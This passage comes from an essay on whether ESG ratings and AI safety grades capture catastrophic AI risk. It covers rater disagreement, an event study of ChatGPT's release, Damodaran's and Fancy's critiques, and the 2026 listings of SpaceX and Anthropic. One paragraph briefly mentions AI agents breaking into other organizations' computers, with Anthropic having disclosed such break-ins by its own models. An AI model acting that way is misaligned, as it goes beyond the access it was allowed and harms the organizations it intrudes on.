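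SpaceX's AI developer, xAI, got an F in the Safety Index a month later. The two bad marks have different causes, so one doesn't confirm the other. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure linking the results of dangerous-capability tests to decisions about releasing models. None of the reasons Eco-Business gives for the CCC involves AI safety. A rocket company with the same share structure and controversies but no AI business might well have received a CCC too.

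### Disagreement among raters

The best-known study of disagreement between ESG raters is *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), by Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon. They compared six raters, including MSCI and Sustainalytics, and found correlations between pairs of raters from 0.38 to 0.71, averaging 0.54. A correlation of 1 would mean that two raters' scores moved together perfectly, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

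"Aggregate Confusion: The Divergence of ESG Ratings" attributes 56% of the divergence between raters to measurement, 38% to scope and only 6% to weights, which are the importance each rater gives to an issue. Measurement differs when raters use different evidence for the same quality, for instance when one judges labor practices by staff turnover and another by lawsuits. Scope differs when one rater includes an issue that another leaves out. The study also found that a rater's overall opinion of a company seemed to influence the scores it gave that company on particular issues.

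Assessments of AI safety disagree for similar reasons. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a site that considers a wider range of safety practices, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%, and the Safety Index also put Google DeepMind well ahead. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's policy contains more explicit commitments, while other assessments give credit for practices such as publishing safety research. An investor choosing the safer of the two companies would have to decide which kind of evidence matters more.

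Scores that disagree can still be useful. If two raters measured the same quality and made independent errors of equal size, a correlation of 0.54 would mean that 54% of the variation in each one's scores reflected that quality. Averaging six such raters would raise the share to about 88%. But averaging only reduces errors that differ between raters, so it can't correct the scores if all six leave out catastrophic risk.

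A working paper cited the bunching of companies near the boundaries between MSCI's letter grades as evidence that MSCI's rating committee was influencing the results. MSCI replied in 2026 that the current scores of about 9,000 issuers show no systematic bunching and that it had dealt with earlier patterns by updating its method. Even if MSCI is right, the absence of bunching doesn't show that the scores predict anything.

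### Testing ESG scores against AI risks

Ceccarelli and Wang (*The Social Risks of Generative AI*, 2026) tested whether ESG scores contain useful information about AI risks, treating each score as a noisy signal of how well a company manages social risks. They used the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022 as a moment when investors suddenly became more aware of AI's capabilities and risks. They took MSCI scores from before the release and measured how US companies' shares performed from one trading day before it to ten days after, relative to what each share's usual relationship to the market would predict.

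Shares in the lowest-scoring fifth of companies did 2.9 percentage points worse than expected, while those in the highest-scoring fifth did about 1 point better, a gap of roughly 4 points. Most of the effect came from the lowest fifth, which did 2.3 points worse than the middle fifth after adjustments for factors such as size and industry. The differences among the better-scoring groups were not statistically significant.

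Low-scoring companies might simply be worse businesses. To test this, Ceccarelli and Wang identified the roughly 17% of companies in the sample most exposed to AI, based on growth in AI-skilled staff, how much of their work AI could do and how much data they held. ESG scores were much more strongly related to returns in this group. Once the researchers allowed for that difference, scores had no significant relationship with returns among the other companies. The social part of the score mattered most, especially data privacy and security.

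Option prices offered some further evidence. A put option pays out if a share price falls, and some puts pay only after a very large fall, so they work like insurance against a crash. After ChatGPT's release, this insurance became more expensive for low-scoring companies relative to high-scoring ones, but analysts did not change their earnings forecasts differently for the two groups. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors were demanding a higher return for bearing the risk of rare, large losses. However, the option result is statistically weaker than the share-price result. If AI were the cause, one would also expect a stronger effect among companies with high AI exposure, but the effect was not significantly stronger there. They suggest that the smaller sample and noisier data may explain this.

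One two-week period could also reflect unrelated news, so Ceccarelli and Wang looked at a second event, the brief removal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Low-scoring companies again did worse, particularly those with high AI exposure. Over 2023 and 2024, however, the low-scoring companies in the high-exposure group outperformed the high-scoring ones by about 55%. The researchers see this as investors' reward for bearing risk. A simpler explanation could also be that investors had sold these shares too cheaply, although prices did not rebound in the first month.

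The most direct evidence that ESG scores are informative comes from later security incidents rather than share prices. Companies with higher scores in October 2022 were significantly less likely to suffer cyberattacks and data breaches in 2023 and 2024. So a noisy score can predict actual incidents, at least when it includes evidence about the problem and the problem happens often enough to be counted.

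Neither condition holds for catastrophic AI risk. Ceccarelli and Wang excluded technology companies to study businesses that use AI rather than develop it, so their results don't apply directly to companies like Anthropic. The harms they considered were data breaches, discrimination, misinformation and faulty products. A company can protect customer records well without knowing how to control a system more capable than its staff.

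Researchers could similarly test whether AI safety grades predict smaller incidents, such as stolen models or AI agents breaking into other organizations' computers. The Safety Index covers only nine companies, so the rank correlation between grades and incidents would have to be about 0.7 to be statistically significant. The companies that look hardest for problems may also report the most, so a simple count of incidents could make Anthropic, which disclosed break-ins by its own models, look worse than a developer that never checked.

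## What ratings can reach and change

In June 2026, SpaceX carried out the largest initial public offering in history up to then, one day after MSCI gave it the lowest grade. A better grade might have raised the price slightly, but the low grade clearly did not keep buyers away. Even an accurate score for catastrophic AI risk would reduce the danger only if it led someone to act differently. Investors could charge reckless developers more for capital or vote against their managers, and governments or insurers could use the score in their decisions.

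### Values and value

In *Sounding good or Doing good?*, the finance professor Aswath Damodaran (2020) argued that ESG's promoters conflate separate questions: whether good behavior makes a company more valuable, whether investors earn more from it, and whether society benefits. He also doubted that raters would ever agree on what good behavior is, because each person's answer depends on their own morals.

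His test for whether ESG affects a company's value is the "It Proposition". To affect value, "it" has to change either the company's cash flows, through growth, profit margins or more efficient investment, or the risk in those cash flows, which shows up in the cost of capital. Good companies may pass the test because customers and staff prefer them. But bad companies may also do better, if customers care mostly about price and investors about profit.

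Damodaran looked at two decades of research and found only a weak link between ESG and profitability. He found better evidence that bad companies pay more for funding and suffer more disasters, such as BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. In one study, companies with a history of ESG violations returned 3.5% less than expected, though he noted that the study missed companies that behaved badly without getting into trouble. He concluded that ESG's advocates have a stronger case for telling companies not to be bad than for telling them to be good.

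Damodaran later became harsher. In slides from 2023, he disputed that companies with high scores are less risky, and complained that rating firms began selling their scores as a measure of risk only after fossil fuel shares surged in 2022. In *ESG Is Beyond Redemption* (2023), he wrote that ESG began as a measure of goodness and that its salespeople switched to promising higher returns when goodness didn't sell.

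None of this was about AI safety, but his test is easy to apply to it. Under that test, as under financial materiality, a precaution that only protects strangers doesn't count. His complaint about values seems weaker here than for most ESG issues. Investors disagree about whether gambling or nuclear power is wrong, but hardly anyone disputes that mass death is bad. They disagree about how likely AI is to cause it and which precautions work, and better evidence could narrow that disagreement.

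Morningstar's *Is Aswath Damodaran right in his criticism of ESG?* replied that most ESG investing today is about risk, and that goodness belongs to an older tradition called socially responsible investing. Morningstar owns Sustainalytics, which sells ESG ratings, but the large raters' published methods support its reply. But *The end of ESG* argues that if ESG is a set of factors that affect value, it is "extremely important and nothing special", since every analyst should consider such factors anyway. On that view, an analyst could include the risk of an AI disaster in an ordinary valuation of Anthropic without any ESG score.

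Investors may not be doing that either. Two days after the filing, Damodaran (2026) published his own valuation of the company in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* and called the filing "filled with distractions". A week earlier, he had argued that investors would price Anthropic and OpenAI on measures such as annualized revenue instead of estimating what the companies were worth. If he is right, even an accurate warning about rare, large losses would have little effect on the share price.

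### Who gets the money

Tariq Fancy, who used to run sustainable investing at BlackRock, the world's largest investment firm, called the practice "a dangerous placebo that harms the public interest" in his essay *The Secret Diary of a 'Sustainable Investor'* (2021). When a fund sells an oil company's shares, another investor buys them. The company neither gains nor loses money from the sale, and it keeps drilling. The public may also come to think that markets are solving the problem and push less for laws that would solve it. In an interview with The FinReg Pod (2021), Fancy discussed why the private sector is poorly equipped to deal with climate change on its own.

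Fancy wrote about climate, so applying his argument to AI is an inference, but one early investment in Anthropic fits it well. Ellmen (2026) reports in *The AI backlash is hitting sustainable investors* that the Ford Foundation, Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation together bought 250,000 Anthropic shares for $7.5 million in 2024, partly because they approved of the company's mission. The foundations made an excellent investment, but the seller was the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX, so their money went to FTX's creditors and did not fund any safety research.

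The argument is weaker when a company sells new shares or bonds, because the company then gets the money. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A rating probably has the most influence just before such a sale, and both companies received their ratings then. AI developers may also have to return to the markets often. In June, SpaceX was reportedly considering a bond sale of up to $20 billion, partly to expand its AI business.

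Even trading in existing shares can have a small effect if enough investors avoid a company, because the remaining investors will want a higher return for holding more of it. In the earlier valuation example, a bad rating that raised the discount rate from 8% to 8.1% would cut the company's value from 100 to 98.8. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, that is a loss of more than $18 billion, enough to justify some expensive precautions.

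Even this small an effect is doubtful for a frontier developer. Eco-Business reports that MSCI found companies with higher ESG ratings have historically had lower costs of capital, but Damodaran points out that successful companies may simply find it easier to behave well. *Applying Economics*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, criticizes investors who cut a company's discount rate because of a good ESG record, since a risk mainly affects expected cash flows. A 10% chance of losing a $1 million payment lowers the expected payment to $900,000, whatever the discount rate. Anthropic's shares fell below their $83 offer price in the first week and reached $121.04 by December 3, so any effect of its High rating from Sustainalytics would be impossible to isolate.

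If ratings raised the cost of capital for reckless developers, investors who ignored the ratings would earn more. Damodaran calls it inconsistent to promise companies cheaper capital for good behavior and their investors higher returns, at least after prices have adjusted.

### Votes and information

Investors can also keep their shares and use them to press for change. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small fund with about $40 million of ExxonMobil shares, spent $30 million on a campaign that put three climate-minded directors on the oil company's board. Such campaigns usually fail. Damodaran cites a study of one activist investor's ESG campaigns at 613 companies, which found that 18% of the campaigns succeeded. Shares in the companies where they succeeded then did better than expected. A credible safety score could give such a campaign some evidence, but the campaign would still need shareholders'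 votes.

A score might also help non-investors, such as a small insurer or corporate customer with no AI specialists, as long as the rater reported safety separately from copyright disputes and conflicts of interest. A regulator that can demand a developer's internal test results would learn little from a score based on public documents.

AI companies' reporting of carbon emissions supports Fancy's preference for laws. According to Raimonde and Maxwell (2026), in *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street*, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had disclosed its emissions or published a sustainability report by August 2026, and many investors had stopped asking. But a California law was about to make large companies report emissions from their operations and energy use. Anthropic had therefore begun measuring its footprint and hired a specialist in sustainability reporting, and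 OpenAI was advertising for a head of ESG reporting. Because both companies rent much of their computing power, the law may still let them put off reporting most of their emissions until 2027.

Fancy's fear that ESG displaces regulation has less support for AI. The EU and California passed laws on catastrophic AI risk while the big raters had no separate heading for it, and few voters have heard of these ratings. A widely advertised "AI safety grade" for investors might do more to weaken demand for regulation.

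### The American backlash

ESG has also become a political target in the United States, mostly because of climate. In 2021 Texas passed a law requiring state pension and school funds to sell their holdings in financial firms that "boycott" energy companies. The state's school endowment cited the law in 2024 when it withdrew about $8.5 billion from BlackRock. A 2023 Florida law requires managers of public money to consider only "pecuniary" factors, meaning ones they expect to have a material effect on risk or return.

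Opponents have also gone to court. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that the three had used their stakes in coal producers to reduce output and raise prices. A federal judge let most of the case go ahead in August 2025. Another judge ruled in January 2025 that American Airlines had been disloyal to the workers in its retirement plan by letting BlackRock's ESG goals influence how their savings were managed. He later awarded no damages because the workers had not proved a loss.

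Under President Trump, the Securities and Exchange Commission moved to scrap its rules on climate disclosure. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a group of banks committed to cutting the emissions they finance, shut down because so many members left. Raimonde and Maxwell report that investors put about $485 billion into ESG and environmental funds in 2021 and took out $82 billion in 2025. The retreat may be leveling off. About a quarter of shareholders at large technology companies still vote for better climate disclosure, according to an executive at the sustainable investor Trillium, and European investors are asking as many questions about emissions as before.

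The best argument behind the backlash is about fiduciary duty, the legal obligation to manage other people's money in their interest. A teacher can't easily move her pension, so a manager who accepts a lower return to support a cause is spending her money on it without asking her. For example, one ESG fund for American teachers and academics returned 13.88% in 2017, against 14.34% for its benchmark, and blamed its ESG criteria for the difference.

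But this argument still allows managers to consider AI risk. Under a test like Florida's, a manager could avoid a developer because the government might ban its main product, but not simply because the product might kill people abroad. It is less clear how the test would treat a universal owner, which would gain from a safer developer through its other holdings. If several large investors jointly pressed AI companies to slow down, they might also face an antitrust claim like the one over coal.

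So far the dispute has barely touched AI safety. Ellmen notes that opposition to data centers is strong in Republican and Democratic states alike. Bird and colleagues cite a lawsuit in which Florida, a state that is restricting ESG investing, accuses OpenAI of letting ChatGPT aid mass shooters. The dispute could spread to AI safety if raters put catastrophic AI risk under the ESG label. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, called ESG a "scam" in 2022 after Tesla lost its place in an ESG version of the S&P 500 index.

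### Europe's rules for raters

Under an EU regulation that took effect in July 2026, firms that sell ESG ratings in the EU need permission to operate, and the European Securities and Markets Authority supervises them. Raters must publish their methods, manage conflicts of interest and keep ratings separate from consulting. They must also state whether a rating covers financial risk to the company, the company's effects on society and the environment, or both.

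That last rule could correct the common belief that a good rating means a company is safe for the public. It won't make raters count catastrophic AI risk, because the regulation bars public authorities from interfering with the content or methods of ratings. But raters are free to sell a separate score for the harm an AI developer could do to society.

European rules may also give a bad grade more effect than it has in the United States. Eco-Business suggests that SpaceX's CCC rating could complicate demand from European sustainable funds, which face stricter disclosure and labeling rules.

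### Companies without public shares

Until June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX were all private. Most sustainable investors buy only publicly traded shares, so they had no shares in these companies to sell or vote. Private companies also disclose much less, which makes them harder to rate.

Sustainalytics has tried to cover some of them by rating their controversies, as it does for public companies. In a June 2026 report, Bird and colleagues examined the Morningstar PitchBook Unicorn 30, an index of large private companies that included all three developers and Mistral, a French developer. They found no event above Category 2 on the five-category scale, so none was serious enough to affect an ESG risk rating.

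OpenAI accounted for more than 70% of the intellectual property controversies. It was also the only company with controversies under "social impact of products", because of allegations that misuse of ChatGPT had contributed to harmful incidents. Meta, which has been public for years, was rated Category 4 for the harm done by product quality and safety problems and Category 3 for the financial risk. Bird and colleagues suggest that limited disclosure may be keeping the private companies' ratings mild, and they expect more lawsuits and scrutiny as the best-known ones go public.

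High valuations, which reflect investors' expectations, also make an AI developer's controversies look less serious. Sustainalytics judges the financial risk of an event at a private company by comparing the likely cost with the company's market value. A cost of $1 billion would have been about 8% of Mistral's value in April 2026 but only 0.12% of OpenAI's. Sustainalytics rates the harm separately, but that rating also depends on somebody finding out about the harm.

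### The listings of 2026

Going public changed some of this. Markets can for the first time price AI developers on publicly disclosed numbers (Carvão, 2026, *Making Sense Of The AI IPO Tsunami Heading For Wall Street*). Investors who care about safety can also buy shares with voting rights. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19 (MarketWatch, 2026, *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100*). OpenAI announced in June that it had filed a confidential S-1 (PYMNTS, 2026, *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever*). In November its president, Greg Brockman, said the company expected to be ready to list in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

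A vote is worth little, however, if the founders have most of the votes, and they have unusual power at several of the leading American developers:

| Company | Publicly traded? | Who has control |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Since June 2026 | Musk, with about 82% of the votes |
| Anthropic | Since November 2026 | Largely the founders, through a special class of share |
| Meta | Yes | Mark Zuckerberg, through shares with extra votes |
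| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Yes | Founders hold shares with extra votes |
| OpenAI | No | A nonprofit foundation appoints the board |

SpaceX gives its shareholders especially little power. Only holders of Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, can remove Musk from the board or his executive posts, and he owns 93.6% of them. Shareholders must also take disputes to individual arbitration instead of joining a class action. The heads of large public pension funds in New York and California objected to this "extreme" structure before SpaceX went public, and a Danish pension fund refused to buy the shares, but Musk kept his control.

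In 2019 investors forced changes at WeWork, a founder-led office-rental company. WeWork revised its governance and then abandoned its share sale after investors objected to its founder's extra votes and doubted its business model. It needed money that investors would not give it, while SpaceX easily found buyers for its shares.

Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to remain in charge indefinitely. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body, can elect directors, but he reads the S-1 as letting the founders and employees overrule it. The trust would take over once enough founders leave, and he thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. He also reads the core business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals without this, so a shareholder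 worried about loss of control would be asking the company to give up the plan its founders consider essential.

Founder control could also help safety. Damodaran notes that founder-controlled companies can make choices that outside shareholders might block, and a founder worried about catastrophe could delay a model despite the lost revenue. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation (The Irish Times, 2026, *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*), so its directors have some legal room to do this. But ESG raters usually treat concentrated voting power as a governance risk, so they could mark a company down for the arrangement that lets it put safety ahead of profit. Whether the arrangement makes the company safer depends on the founders, and shareholders can't replace them if the founders stop prioritizing safety.

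Index funds further weaken the influence of ratings because they generally have to buy a company's shares when it joins the index they track, whatever its ESG rating. Nasdaq now lets large newly listed companies join its Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days rather than months, and Anthropic will join on December 21. Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026) gives one estimate that index funds would buy more than $19 billion of Anthropic's shares in the first month, and another that they would buy the equivalent of 29% of the shares sold in the offering. SpaceX can't yet join the S&P 500 because of its short trading history, its earnings record and the small share of its stock in public hands, not because of its CCC rating.

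Ratings have even less influence over some developers abroad. Ellmen names DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot as major Chinese developers. Foreign investors can trade Alibaba's shares, but a developer that depends on a government or a few private backers has little reason to care how a Western pension fund views its ESG grade. If ratings made capital much more expensive for the listed American companies that cautious investors usually target, some development might move to places where raters have less information and investors have no vote.
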